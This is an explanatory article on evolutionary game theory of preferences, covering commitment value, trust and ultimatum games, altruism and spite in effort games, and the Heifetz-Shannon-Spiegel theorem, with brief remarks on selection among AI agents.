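# Evolution of preferences: which utility functions survive selection, and what this implies for AI agents whose values others can read

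## Selection on preferences instead of behaviour

The evolution of preferences is a branch of economic theory, with roots in biology, that studies where preferences come from. Ordinary economic models take preferences as given and predict behaviour from them. In models of preference evolution, agents also act on their preferences, but only the material results of their actions determine which kinds of agent become common and which die out. A preference can therefore spread or vanish for reasons that have little to do with how well its holders satisfy it.

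In their survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) find that agents who care only about material success end up with the most of it if they decide alone, or if they belong to a large, well-mixed population where nobody can see anyone else's preferences. When agents know each other's preferences, this result fails in virtually all games, because others react to what an agent wants as well as to what it does. Economists built these models to describe people, but the reasoning requires only agents that choose by some ranking of outcomes and a process that multiplies the successful ones. Populations of AI agents could meet both conditions, and others may be able to inspect their dispositions.

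### Games, equilibria and stable strategies

Fitness, written π, is the material payoff that determines how fast a type of agent spreads, whether or not the agent cares about it. In biology, fitness means surviving and leaving offspring. Economists seldom model it in that detail and instead use the payoffs of a game to represent evolutionary success.

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives a player's own fitness in the version used from here on.

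| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player's best reply to another player's strategy is the strategy that best satisfies their own preferences. For a player who cares only about their own fitness, defection is the best reply to both cooperation (5 beats 3) and defection (1 beats 0). In a Nash equilibrium, every player is playing a best reply to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. When both players care only about their own fitness, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each of them 1, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

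Players can also choose at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) illustrates this with the stag hunt, a game between two hunters. Hunting hare yields 1 whatever the other hunter does. Hunting stag yields more than 1, say 2, if both hunt stag, and nothing otherwise. If each hunter picks stag with probability one half, both expect 1 from either choice, so neither can gain by switching. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as are both always hunting stag and both always hunting hare.

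The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a stricter test in 1973. Suppose that nearly the whole population, the residents, plays strategy x, while a small share ε of mutants plays y, and that pairs form at random. Strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every possible y, the residents earn strictly more on average whenever the mutants are rare enough:

(1−ε)·π(x,x) + ε·π(x,y) > (1−ε)·π(y,x) + ε·π(y,y)

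Here π(x,y) is the fitness of someone who plays x against y. When ε is close to zero, almost every meeting is with a resident, who plays x, so the comparison usually depends on how well x and y do against x. How well they do against y matters only if they tie against x.

Defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes because resident defectors earn 1+4ε on average, while cooperating mutants earn 3ε. Cooperation fails because a lone defector among cooperators earns 5 while they earn 3. The half-and-half equilibrium of the stag hunt fails on the tie-break. A mutant who always hunts stag earns 1 against residents, the same as a resident does. Against a fellow mutant it earns 2, while a resident would earn 1.5.

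An evolutionarily stable strategy is always a Nash equilibrium strategy of the game whose payoffs are fitness. Alger and Weibull note that a population that has settled on such a strategy behaves exactly as if its members were deliberately maximising their own fitness. In this older theory, though, agents don't maximise anything. An agent's type is a strategy, which it inherits and plays.

### The three-step loop

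In the indirect evolutionary approach, agents inherit a utility function u rather than a strategy. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use it to describe consistent choice, without assuming that anyone actually calculates it. In each round, agents meet and play a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are their own utilities. Their actions also earn them fitness, according to a table that is the same for everyone. Utility functions whose carriers earn above-average fitness make up a larger share of the population in the next round.

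In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt distinguish subjective payoffs, which drive choice, from objective payoffs, which drive selection. In their trust game, one player decides whether to trust the other, who, if trusted, can exploit the trust and take 1 or reward it and take a smaller amount r. A conscience of strength m lowers the utility of exploiting to 1−m, so a player whose m exceeds 1−r rewards trust. Pangs of conscience don't reduce material payoffs, so m affects fitness only through the players' actions. Selection therefore cannot distinguish a conscience just strong enough to change the action from one ten times stronger.

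In the prisoner's dilemma, a type that dislikes exploiting cooperators might lose 3 units of utility whenever it defects on one. Its utility equals its fitness in every other outcome, but defecting on a cooperator gives it 5 in fitness and only 2 in utility. It therefore prefers to cooperate with someone who will cooperate (3 over 2) and to defect against someone who will defect (1 over 0).

If this guilt-prone agent knows it is facing a payoff maximiser (*homo oeconomicus*), whose utility is its own fitness, it defects, because the payoff maximiser will defect whatever the other agent does. If it knows it is facing an agent so fond of cooperating that it always does, it cooperates. Its utility function is the same in both cases, but no inherited action, cooperate or defect, could produce both responses. The older theory is a special case. If each type's utility function makes one strategy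 best against every opponent, selecting among preferences amounts to selecting among strategies.

Payoff maximisers also behave differently with different opponents in games where the best reply depends on what the opponent does. Alger's example is fishing in a shared lake, where a fisher who puts in effort x earns (10 − y/2)x − x² when the other puts in y. The payoff maximiser's best reply is 5 − y/4, so two payoff maximisers settle at an effort of 4 each. A spiteful fisher, whose utility subtracts half of the other's fitness, fishes harder, at about 4.52, and a payoff maximiser facing one cuts back to about 3.87.

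When two guilt-prone agents meet in the prisoner's dilemma, each wants to do what the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the agents' preferences alone do not determine which one they play. Whether guilt spreads depends on which equilibrium they play. Suppose a tenth of the population is guilt-prone, the rest are payoff maximisers, and everyone can see whom they face. If guilt-prone pairs cooperate, a guilt-prone agent earns 3 in a tenth of its meetings and 1 in the others, an average of 1.2, while payoff maximisers earn 1, so guilt spreads. If guilt-prone pairs defect, everybody earns 1 and the population mix does not change. Guilt also loses its advantage if types are hidden, because a guilt-prone agent who cannot tell partners apart, and knows that nine in ten will defect, prefers to defect as well.

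A definition of stability for preferences must therefore specify which equilibria count, and authors differ on this. Alger and Weibull use a demanding definition, in which a preference type is evolutionarily stable only if it earns strictly more than rare mutants in every equilibrium, and unstable if some mutant, however rare, earns more in at least one. The payoff maximisers in the example are then unstable when types are visible, because guilt-prone mutants earn more in the equilibrium where pairs of them cooperate. Many types are neither stable nor unstable under this definition.

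### Fast learning, slow selection

The loop assumes that play settles into equilibrium long before the mix of preferences changes. The usual defence is that people can switch strategies quickly, whereas preferences change only as members of the population are gradually replaced. Most papers test only whether a rare mutant would do better once play has settled, without modelling the process over time. Alger and Weibull require only that mutants be unable to invade a population that is in equilibrium, not that the population always be in one.

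Sandholm (2001), in *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, did follow the process. His players choose between two actions, A and B, and each has a private bias, a number they add to the fitness of A when comparing the actions. Players with a bias above some threshold choose A. How fast a bias spreads depends only on the fitness of the action it leads to. Behaviour is in equilibrium at every instant, as if players learned infinitely fast. In an appendix, Sandholm also lets learning run at a finite speed and reports that his conclusions hardly change.

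Write x for the share of players choosing A. In the standard theory x grows at the rate x·g(x), where g(x) is positive when A is the fitter action and negative when it is the less fit one. With evolving preferences the rate becomes

x·g(x) / (1 − Λf)

where f is the density of players who are indifferent between the actions, and Λ measures how much the relative fitness of A rises as more players take it up. In games where crowding spoils an action Λ is negative. The denominator is then above 1 and behaviour changes more slowly than in the standard theory: as players biased towards A multiply, A gets less attractive and the waverers leave it for B. In coordination games, where an action gains from being common, Λ is positive and the waverers pile in. As Λf approaches 1 the rate goes to infinity. The equilibrium that the population was playing disappears, and a sizeable part of it switches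 at once, although preferences have only drifted. Sandholm relates this to Timur Kuran's account of the revolutions in Iran in 1978–79 and Eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised nearly everyone and which Kuran traces to small shifts in what people privately preferred.

Players in Sandholm's model need to learn only how common each action is in the population. Fast learning is a less plausible assumption in models with visible preferences, because residents must already know how to play against a type they hardly ever meet.

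### What can do the selecting

The loop does not require genes. Children may adopt their parents' preferences, or adults may imitate whoever is doing well. Alger calls the people who end up with one's preferences "cultural offspring". Sandholm adds an interpretation in which nobody dies or changes their preferences. If success leads to more interactions, the preferences of successful people are present in a growing share of all interactions, and the mathematics is the same. The loop can also work by copying software, since an operator who runs more instances of the agents that earn well and shuts down the rest is selecting for whatever dispositions made them earn.

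The meaning of π depends on the channel. A taste for long working hours might raise income and lower the number of children, so it could become more common through imitation but less common through inheritance. A theorem about π applies to whichever quantity governs the spread of types, and anyone using the theorem has to identify that quantity for each application.

### Origins of the approach

The oldest idea in this theory is commitment. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a player can gain by being bound to a course of action, because others who know this will adjust their own behaviour. He was writing about strategy, and some time passed before anyone treated a preference as this kind of commitment.

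In 1976 the economist Gary Becker argued that selection for traits with greater genetic fitness may largely explain the preferences that economists attribute to "human nature". Collins (2011), in *Rotten kids and altruism*, works through Becker's numerical example. An egoist could gain $800 by an act that costs an altruist $5,000. The altruist, who has been sharing income with the egoist, would then be poorer and give less, and the egoist would lose more in gifts than the act brought in. The egoist therefore refrains, so altruism saves the altruist $5,000. Collins objects that the argument fails if the two amounts are swapped, or if the altruist's gifts are spread over a large group.

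Hirshleifer (1977) took up the same theme a year later in *Economics from a Biological Viewpoint*. According to Collins (2013), in a commentary of the same title, Hirshleifer was scathing about economists' lack of interest in where tastes come from and faulted Becker for assuming a level of altruism instead of explaining it.

*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) models the emergence of tastes that help people commit to actions they will later find unattractive. For example, being known to blush when lying can help a person in situations that require trust. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari formalised the idea in an influential 1992 model, a two-player game in which players know each other's preferences and a taste for reciprocity is evolutionarily stable. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* (Güth and Kliemt, 1998) later gave the method its name and applied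 it to a game of trust.

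## Why a visible preference can pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt benefits an agent only when it meets another guilt-prone agent. Some other preferences benefit even a single holder in a population of payoff maximisers, because the payoff maximisers treat that holder differently. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, use a version with 4 euros and offers in whole euros. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 euro, since the alternative is nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers no more. But if the proposer knows that the responder would rather both get nothing than accept less than 2 euros, the proposer does best to offer 2.

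### Commitment value

If the proposer still offered 1 euro, the tough responder would reject it and end up 1 euro worse off than a payoff maximiser. But the proposer raises the offer to 2 euros, so the tough responder gets 2 euros instead of 0. This gain of 2 euros is the preference's commitment value, which is the fitness its holder gains because the other player knows of the preference and therefore acts differently. After subtracting the 1 euro loss from acting on the preference, the tough responder is 1 euro ahead of a payoff maximiser.

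In general, let x be what a payoff maximiser does and y what the other player does when facing one. Let x′ be what the holder of some other preference does and y′ what the other player does on seeing that preference. The holder's advantage over the payoff maximiser is then

π(x′,y′) − π(x,y) = [π(x′,y′) − π(x′,y)] + [π(x′,y) − π(x,y)]

The first bracket is the commitment value. The second can't be positive, because x is already the best reply to y in terms of fitness. So against the same opponent, a preference can do better than payoff maximising only if it changes what the opponent does and the gain from that change exceeds the loss in the second bracket. Alger and Weibull similarly split the effect of a small change in preferences, and call the part that comes from the opponent's response the strategic-commitment effect.

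All this happens in a single encounter. In repeated dealings, a payoff maximiser may also reject a low offer today to get better ones tomorrow, but that requires foresight rather than a special preference. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, likewise distinguish people who act as if they were trustworthy to protect their reputation from those who are trustworthy without any such reason.

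Even in a single encounter, a player can learn about a stranger from reputation or from a signal, meaning anything the stranger does or shows that reveals their type, such as Frank's blush. Some researchers have therefore classed the evolution of tough responders as an effect of reputation. Akdeniz and van Veelen consider this defensible but prefer to call it commitment, because reputation only provides the information and the gain comes from what proposers do with it.

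### Revenge that nobody has to take

The taste for reciprocity in Güth and Yaari's 1992 model is stable because of a gain of this kind. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) describes this taste in a later model with sequential moves, where people who are harmed retaliate even though it is too late to prevent the damage. He finds that mutants with this incentive reproduce more successfully.

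Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, spell out what Güth and Yaari's assumption of recognisable preferences would mean in a small ultimatum game. The proposer divides a resource of size 2 and can only split it evenly or offer the responder a small amount ε. Payoff-maximising responders accept either offer. Vengeful responders accept the even split but reject the low offer, because rejecting it gives them a utility of ρ, which is between ε and 1. Rejection still leaves them with a fitness of 0.

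If proposers can see which type they face, they offer ε to payoff maximisers and 1 to vengeful responders. With ε = 0.1, a vengeful responder earns ten times as much as a payoff maximiser and never has to reject anything. Vengefulness does not affect how a player proposes, so the two types do equally well as proposers and the vengeful type spreads, however rare it is at first.

The even split wins because it is the only alternative to ε, not because this reasoning favours fairness as such. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that selection favours ever higher demands when responders can commit to any minimum and proposers can see it. In the game with 4 euros, a responder who insists on 3 gets 3, since the proposer prefers 1 euro to none.

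### The trust game

Trustworthiness can make both players better off, whereas toughness wins its holder a larger share of a fixed sum. Trustworthiness also shows more clearly how much depends on what others can see. *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) analyses a version of the trust game in which both players earn s if the trustor does not trust the trustee, and r if the trustor does and the trustee rewards that trust. If the trustee exploits the trust, the trustor earns 0 and the trustee earns 1. Let s be 0.3 and r be 0.6.

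A payoff-maximising trustee exploits trust because doing so earns them 1, while rewarding it earns them 0.6. A trustor who expects this keeps the 0.3, and both players miss the chance to earn 0.6 each. A trustworthy trustee has a conscience that lowers the utility of exploiting by more than 0.4, so they prefer to reward trust. Players meet at random and are equally likely to take either role. A player's conscience doesn't affect how they act as a trustor, so the types differ only in what they earn as trustees.

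If trustors can see the trustee's type, they trust trustworthy trustees, which earns them 0.6 instead of 0.3, and refuse exploiters, which earns them 0.3 instead of 0. Trustworthy trustees then earn 0.6 and exploiters 0.3, whatever the population mix, so exploiters die out. The 0.3 difference is the commitment value of the conscience. A trustworthy trustee forgoes 0.4 by not exploiting, but trustors would not have trusted a trustee who was going to take it.

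If types are hidden, trustors know only the share q of trustworthy people in the population. They earn 0.6q on average by trusting, which is more than 0.3 when q is above one half.

| Trustor's information | Trustworthy trustee earns | Exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|
| Type visible | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Type hidden, more than half trustworthy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Type hidden, fewer than half trustworthy | 0.3 | 0.3 |

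As long as most people are trustworthy, everyone trusts. Exploiters then earn more than trustworthy people, so the trustworthy share falls. Trust ends when that share drops to one half. Below that point all trustees earn 0.3, so selection no longer favors either type.

Güth and colleagues add, however, that the decline continues past this point if trustors occasionally trust by mistake. If they do so once in a hundred meetings, exploiters are ahead by 0.004 on average instead of 0.4, so trustworthiness still disappears, but about a hundred times more slowly.

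The same model covers cases where only some trustors can see types. Suppose a trustor sees the trustee's type with probability p, and assume for now that having this ability doesn't lower the trustor's payoff. When most people are trustworthy, trustors who can't see types trust everyone. An exploiter then earns 0.3 from trustors who can see types and 1 from those who can't, or 1 − 0.7p on average, while the trustworthy earn 0.6 from both. Trustworthiness therefore spreads only if p is above 4/7, about 57%. When most people are exploiters, trustors who can't see types trust nobody, so exploiters earn 0.3 and the trustworthy earn 0.3 + 0.3p on average, which is more for any p above zero. If p is between zero and 4/7, selection therefore raises the trustworthy share when it is below one half and lowers it when it is above.

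### Punishing unfair offers when types are hidden

Huck and Oechssler wanted to explain experiments in which 43% of proposers offered an even split and responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter of the sum. They doubted that people can usually recognise a vengeful responder, especially since every responder has a reason to pose as one. In their model, proposers know how many vengeful players there are but not who they are, and vengefulness can still spread if groups are small.

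Suppose all N members of a group make the low offer, and each plays every other member twice, once in each role. A vengeful player gives up ε against each of the N − 1 proposers. As a proposer, however, the same player faces one fewer vengeful responder than a payoff maximiser does, because nobody plays against themselves, and so earns 2 − ε more. The vengeful player does better overall if 2 − ε > ε(N − 1), which simplifies to N < 2/ε.

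With ε = 0.1, the limit is a group of 20. In a group of 10, a vengeful player gives up 0.9 and gains 1.9. In a group of 30, the player still gains 1.9 but gives up 2.9. When six players in the group of 10 are vengeful, all proposers switch to the even split for fear of rejection. Everyone then earns the same, so selection stops.

Huck and Oechssler extend this to a population of any size, made up of groups that split when they reach a maximum size. If that maximum is below 2/ε and mutations are rare, proposers make fair offers almost all the time in the long run, whatever the population's initial state. If the maximum is larger, groups that make and accept low offers can also persist.

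This result depends on proposers choosing their offers rather than inheriting them. When Huck and Oechssler had players inherit complete strategies, low offers almost always prevailed, because even in a group full of vengeful responders, fair offers could not appear until a mutant made one. But choosing offers in their model requires proposers to know the make-up of their group at all times, which Huck and Oechssler themselves call a demanding assumption.

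Vengeful players get ahead in this model by making their rivals poorer than themselves, which works only where one player makes up a noticeable share of everyone else's partners. Their advantage isn't commitment value, because proposers can't tell the types apart and so make both the same offers. Proposers eventually make better offers when the group has more vengeful players, but payoff maximisers benefit from these just as much.

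### Where the commitment argument breaks down

The commitment argument has four premises. First, the other player sees the preference before acting. Second, the preference binds its holder, who acts on it even when another action would then bring more fitness. Third, the other player knows this and therefore acts differently. Fourth, the holder gains more from that change than it loses by acting on the preference.

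The trust game with hidden types shows that without the first premise, toughness is only a disadvantage in a large population, since tough responders get the same offers as everyone else and turn some of them down. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that visibility needn't be perfect, as long as commitment sometimes brings a better offer. They cite an experiment in which people who saw only photographs taken beforehand guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. But that accuracy may not be enough. In the trust game, exploitation remains profitable even when trustors recognise exploiters half the time, as long as most people are trustworthy.

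A visible preference can also be too weak to change behavior. Suppose a trustee gets 1 from exploiting trust and 0.6 from rewarding it. A conscience that lowers the utility of exploiting by 0.3 still leaves it at 0.7, so the trustee prefers to exploit, and a trustor who sees this keeps the money. If exploiting brought only 0.8, the same conscience would lower its utility to 0.5, and the trustee would prefer to reward trust.

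Mimics are a harder problem because they show the outward signs of a commitment and then do whatever benefits them most. A mimic of a tough responder gets the good offers and can still accept the bad ones. According to Akdeniz and van Veelen, once mimics can arise, neither a population of committed responders nor one without any commitment is an equilibrium. They expect an endless contest among proposers, committed responders and mimics.

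People seem able to bind themselves to some extent. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which one player could invest 60 kronor, which then grew to 100, and a second player proposed how to divide the money. When the second players could make promises, more first players invested, and the second players kept their word. In another experiment, by Fehr and Fischbacher, responders held out for more when later proposers could see their decisions, so some were evidently building a reputation for being tougher than they really were. But responders also rejected some offers when later proposers could not see their decisions.

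Some opponents have no reason to change their behaviour in response to a visible preference. A payoff maximiser defects against everybody in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent who visibly always cooperates gets 0 against it, when defecting would have earned 1. Similarly, if a proposer would rather have no deal than give away more than 1 euro, a responder who insists on 2 gets nothing, while a payoff maximiser would accept 1 euro.

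The other player's response to a visible preference may also hurt the person who holds it. A responder who likes the proposer enough to accept an offer of zero will probably be offered zero. Toughness becomes a disadvantage when proposers can choose their partners, because they prefer responders who reject less. Partner choice also helps trustworthy people, since a trustor with two trustees picks the one who will return the money. In games with continuous choices, such as how much effort to put in, whether altruism or spite is advantageous depends on the direction of the other player's response.

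### Commitment and morality

Following Frank, Akdeniz and van Veelen use the commitment argument to explain human morality. Most evolutionary models of cooperation study the prisoner's dilemma and explain cooperation by repeated play, by population structure, which often amounts to kinship, or by the choice of partners. In models with population structure, a willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to benefit someone else tends to evolve, which is different from a willingness to reject an offer when doing so leaves both players poorer.

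Kinship and repetition also don't easily explain why humans cooperate more than other primates. Hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to others in their group as chimpanzees are, and human interactions are no more repeated. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that the difference comes from the games humans play. Humans live by planning ahead and working together, so they often have to act first and rely on what somebody else will do afterwards.

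Akdeniz and van Veelen give friendship as an example. Two people each have good luck, which brings 3, or bad luck, which brings 0. If only one is lucky, that person can help the other, and both end up with 2. If luck is a fair coin toss for each, two friends who always help average 1.75, while two who never do average 1.5. The lucky one always gains by refusing, so people benefit from finding a friend who really cares, and from being such a friend and being recognised as one. Akdeniz and van Veelen think this may be why people value sincerity so much, and why they help a friend who can never return the favour, reasoning that "you would have done the same for me".

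Some of the best evidence comes from how people respond to others' choices. Responders reject fewer unequal offers when a computer generates them, and fewer when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. Someone with a fixed dislike of inequality would reject equally often in all these cases. But if rejection evolved as a way to influence proposers, it makes sense that it depends on whether the proposer had a choice. Similarly, trustees send back more money when the trustor chose to hand it over than when they were simply put in control of it.

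On this account, morality also has an ugly side. A mafia boss who kills subordinates for bringing him too little money is committed in the same sense as a responder who rejects unfair offers. His reputation makes others pay, even though extortion reduces the total available to everyone.

Akdeniz and van Veelen deliberately set aside the question of how people manage to commit, and infer from behaviour that they do. The behaviour fits preferences of the right kind, but it is much weaker evidence that those preferences benefited the people who held them. Most laboratory experiments hide a responder's past from the proposer, so they measure the money a tough responder loses by rejecting offers but not the better offers that a reputation for toughness might bring. The subjects are also unusual, since people from rich Western societies made higher offers, and rejected more, than people in almost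 all of 15 small-scale societies. Huck and Oechssler's model produces vengeful responders even when types are hidden, so rejections of low offers can't by themselves show that people evolved to reject them because others could predict it.

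## When maximising one's own payoff loses

The tough responder and the trustworthy trustee both behave very differently from a payoff maximiser. But many actions come in degrees, such as how hard to work or how many fish to take, so a type can differ from a payoff maximiser by as little as you like. If others can see preferences, some slightly different type will usually beat payoff maximisers.

### The cost and benefit of a small deviation

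Suppose two payoff maximisers have settled on the same action, x*. Replace one of them with a mutant whose slightly different preferences lead it to play x* + d, where d is small. The opponent sees whom it is facing and adjusts. Let s be the slope of the opponent's reply, meaning how far the opponent moves for each unit the mutant moves. The mutant's fitness then changes by approximately

π₁·d + π₂·s·d

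where π₁ is the effect on an agent's fitness of a small increase in its own action, and π₂ is the effect of a small increase in the opponent's action.

The first term is zero. A payoff maximiser chose x* because it gave the highest fitness against that opponent, and a smooth curve is flat at its highest point, so π₁ = 0. The gain is therefore

(effect of the opponent's action on the mutant) × (slope of the opponent's reply) × (change in the mutant's action)

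Deviating directly lowers fitness by an amount that grows with the square of d, while the gain from the opponent's response grows with d itself, so the gain is larger when d is small enough. If the product of the opponent's reaction and that reaction's effect on fitness is negative, a deviation in the opposite direction makes it positive. Small deviations fail to beat payoff maximisation only if the product is exactly zero, for example because the opponent doesn't react or its reaction doesn't affect fitness.

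### A game of effort

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied a game in which this can be worked out exactly. Two agents choose efforts x and y, and the one who chooses x earns

π(x,y) = x(1 + g·y − x)

The number g measures how one agent's effort affects the return on the other's. If g is positive, the agents are working together, and each is more productive when the other works harder. If g is negative, they are competing for the same resource. Setting g = −1/2 gives the fishing lake from earlier, with all efforts divided by ten.

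A payoff maximiser's best reply to y is (1 + g·y)/2, which has a slope of g/2. When two payoff maximisers play each other, each settles at an effort of 1/(2 − g). For g = 1/2, each exerts an effort of 0.667 and earns 0.444.

If one of them works harder by 0.01, the extra effort alone lowers that player's fitness by 0.0001. But the partner responds by raising its own effort by a quarter as much, or 0.0025. Each extra unit of the partner's effort adds about a third of a unit to the first player's fitness, so the response adds a little over 0.0008, about eight times the loss. The net gain peaks when the extra effort is about 0.048 and is gone at 0.095.

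One kind of preference that leads to extra effort is altruism. Let an agent's utility be its own fitness plus α times the other's:

u(x,y) = π(x,y) + α·π(y,x)

An agent with α = 0 maximises its own payoff, one with a positive α is altruistic, and one with a negative α is spiteful. The agent's best reply is (1 + (1+α)·g·y)/2. When an altruist with α = 1/3 meets a payoff maximiser, the altruist puts in 0.727 and the payoff maximiser puts in 0.682. The altruist earns 0.446, more than the 0.444 that payoff maximisers earn with each other. An agent that cares about its partner as much as itself (α = 1) puts in 0.857 against a payoff maximiser and earns only 0.429, so too much altruism does worse than none.

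A payoff maximiser who meets an altruist earns 0.465, more than the altruist does. Altruism still spreads in a large population, because when altruists are rare, nearly all of them meet payoff maximisers and earn 0.446, while nearly all payoff maximisers meet each other and earn 0.444. As Alger and Weibull emphasise, altruists do better here without ever meeting one another, because their altruism changes how others behave.

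### The weight that survives

Once altruists have taken over, a mutant plays against them, and they respond differently from the earlier residents. A stable weight is one that does best against residents who have that same weight. Finding it takes four steps.

1. Residents with weight α reply to a mutant's effort along a line of slope s = (1+α)·g/2.
2. A mutant's preference determines where on that line the pair ends up. The mutant's fitness is highest where 1 + g·y − 2x + s·g·x = 0. The last term is the benefit from the resident's response.
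3. A mutant with weight β actually chooses the effort at which 1 + g·y − 2x + β·g·y = 0.
4. The two conditions agree if β·y = s·x. If the best mutant is to be no different from the residents, then β = α and x = y, so α = s.

The stable weight is therefore equal to the slope of the opponent's reply. Setting α = (1+α)·g/2 and solving gives

α = g/(2 − g)

The mutant's fitness along the residents' reply line is a parabola with a single peak, so a mutant with any weight other than the residents' earns strictly less against them than a resident does. The residents' weight is therefore evolutionarily stable in Maynard Smith and Price's sense, applied to weights instead of strategies. This holds only if all mutants' preferences also put some fixed weight on the other player's fitness. The weight can lose its stability if mutants may have a wider range of preferences.

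| | g = 1/2 | g = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of two payoff maximisers | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Their fitness | 0.444 | 0.160 |
| Stable weight α | 1/3 | −1/5 |
| Effort of two agents with that weight | 0.750 | 0.417 |
| Their fitness | 0.469 | 0.156 |
| Best effort if both do the same | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Fitness at that effort | 0.500 | 0.167 |

When g is 1/2, selection makes everyone altruistic and better off than payoff maximisers would be, but selection stops well short of the best outcome. A more altruistic agent would bear the full burden of its extra effort, while its partner would add only a third as much. When g is −1/2, selection makes everyone spiteful and slightly worse off than payoff maximisers would be. A lone spiteful agent gains because its opponent backs off, but when both are spiteful, neither backs off enough to make up for the extra competition.

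### Why altruism in one case and spite in the other

In both cases the successful mutant works harder than a payoff maximiser. If g is positive, effort helps the partner, so an altruist puts in more. This makes the partner's own effort more productive, so the partner also works harder, which benefits the altruist. If g is negative, effort hurts the other agent, so a spiteful agent puts in more. This depletes the resource, so the other agent cuts back and leaves more for the spiteful one. An altruist in the second case would hold back to spare its opponent, and the opponent would take advantage by doing more.

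Economists call actions strategic complements if more of one agent's action makes the other want to do more too, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. Bester and Güth allowed only weights between 0 and 1 on the other agent's payoff, so for substitutes they concluded that pure self-interest was stable. Bolle (2000), in a comment also titled *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, and Possajennikov (2000) removed this restriction and found that selection favours spite, a negative weight on the other's payoff.

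Alger describes a more general result, proved with Weibull, for games with smooth payoffs in which every pair of agents has a single equilibrium and each agent's action always affects the other's payoff. The weight an agent puts on the other's payoff can be stable only if it equals the slope of the other's reply, so complements lead to altruism and substitutes lead to spite. If an agent's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, payoff maximising is stable.

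This result holds whether an agent's action helps or harms the other. For example, contributions to a shared project always help the other contributor, but they are substitutes if each has reason to give less when the other gives more. A spiteful contributor gives little, and the other makes up part of the shortfall.

Alger and Weibull suggest this could have produced differences between human populations. Hunting big game takes teamwork, so efforts are complements, whereas people who gather scarce food get in each other's way. Selection could therefore have sustained more altruism among hunters of big game than among people who lived on roots and insects. This is a prediction from the model, and it assumes people could tell how altruistic their companions were.

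Biologists reached a very similar result without referring to preferences. In a model by McNamara, Gasson and Houston, animals inherit a rule for responding to a partner's last effort, and each pair keeps adjusting until their efforts settle. Alger shows that an altruist's best reply is a rule of this kind, linear in the partner's effort with a slope that depends on α. Akçay and colleagues used a different utility function, which multiplies an agent's own fitness by a power of the other's, and again found that agents with complementary efforts work harder than payoff maximisers would. According to Alger, it is still an open question whether the pattern holds for all kinds of preferences.

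### The general theorem

In *What to Maximize If You Must* (2002, journal version 2007), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved that in almost every game of a very broad class, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of the distortion is better for the player than none. Bester and Güth's result therefore doesn't just reflect a convenient choice of game and kind of altruism.

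The class contains games with any finite number of players. Each player chooses one or more quantities that can vary continuously, with no upper or lower limit that the player can reach. Payoffs must be smooth enough to differentiate three times. A player's utility is its fitness plus a distortion, called a disposition, and a number τ controls the distortion's strength. At τ = 0 there is no distortion, so the player maximises its own payoff. The distortion could be altruism, spite, a concern for status or something without a name.

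The theorem guarantees only that *some* strength of the distortion is beneficial, and that strength can be negative. For example, altruism and spite are positive and negative strengths of the same distortion. In the effort game with g = 1/2, a small amount of altruism is beneficial but a small amount of spite is not.

"Almost every" has a precise meaning. If the games and distortions can be described by a finite list of numbers, the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all such lists. The set of all smooth games is infinite-dimensional and has no natural notion of volume, so "almost every" there relies on a substitute called prevalence. Suppose we take any game and any distortion and add small random multiples of a few simple terms, such as a player's own action or the product of the two players' actions. With probability one, the result is not an exception.

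At an equilibrium, the derivative of each player's fitness with respect to each of their own actions must be zero, which gives as many equations as there are actions to solve for. An exception also requires the gain from the opponent's response to be zero at that point. This adds an equation but no unknown, and a system with more equations than unknowns has a solution only by coincidence.

Coincidences of this kind can have good reasons, though. Two people who gather plentiful berries in different places don't affect each other, so g = 0 in the effort game. A random perturbation would make g nonzero, but that is no reason to expect the real g to be nonzero.

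In the other half of the theorem, Heifetz and colleagues show that the population fails to converge to payoff maximisers under any selection process in which types with higher average fitness grow faster and growth rates are bounded and continuous. If nearly everyone were a payoff maximiser, types with a little of the beneficial distortion would earn more and, if any were present, multiply. The theorem does not establish where the population goes instead, and it puts no lower limit on the size of the advantage. In the effort game with g = 1/2, an altruist among payoff maximisers gains at most 0.002 per meeting, so altruism could not invade if maintaining it reduced fitness by slightly more than that.

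The argument also requires equilibria to shift gradually when preferences shift. Infinitely repeated games usually have a continuum of equilibria, so it is unclear which one a slightly different agent would play, and the theorem does not apply to these games.

It also does not apply to choices between a few fixed actions, where a slight change in preference often leaves behaviour unchanged. For example, a trustee with a weak conscience still exploits trust. Payoff maximisers can still lose in such games, but beating them may take a large change in preference.

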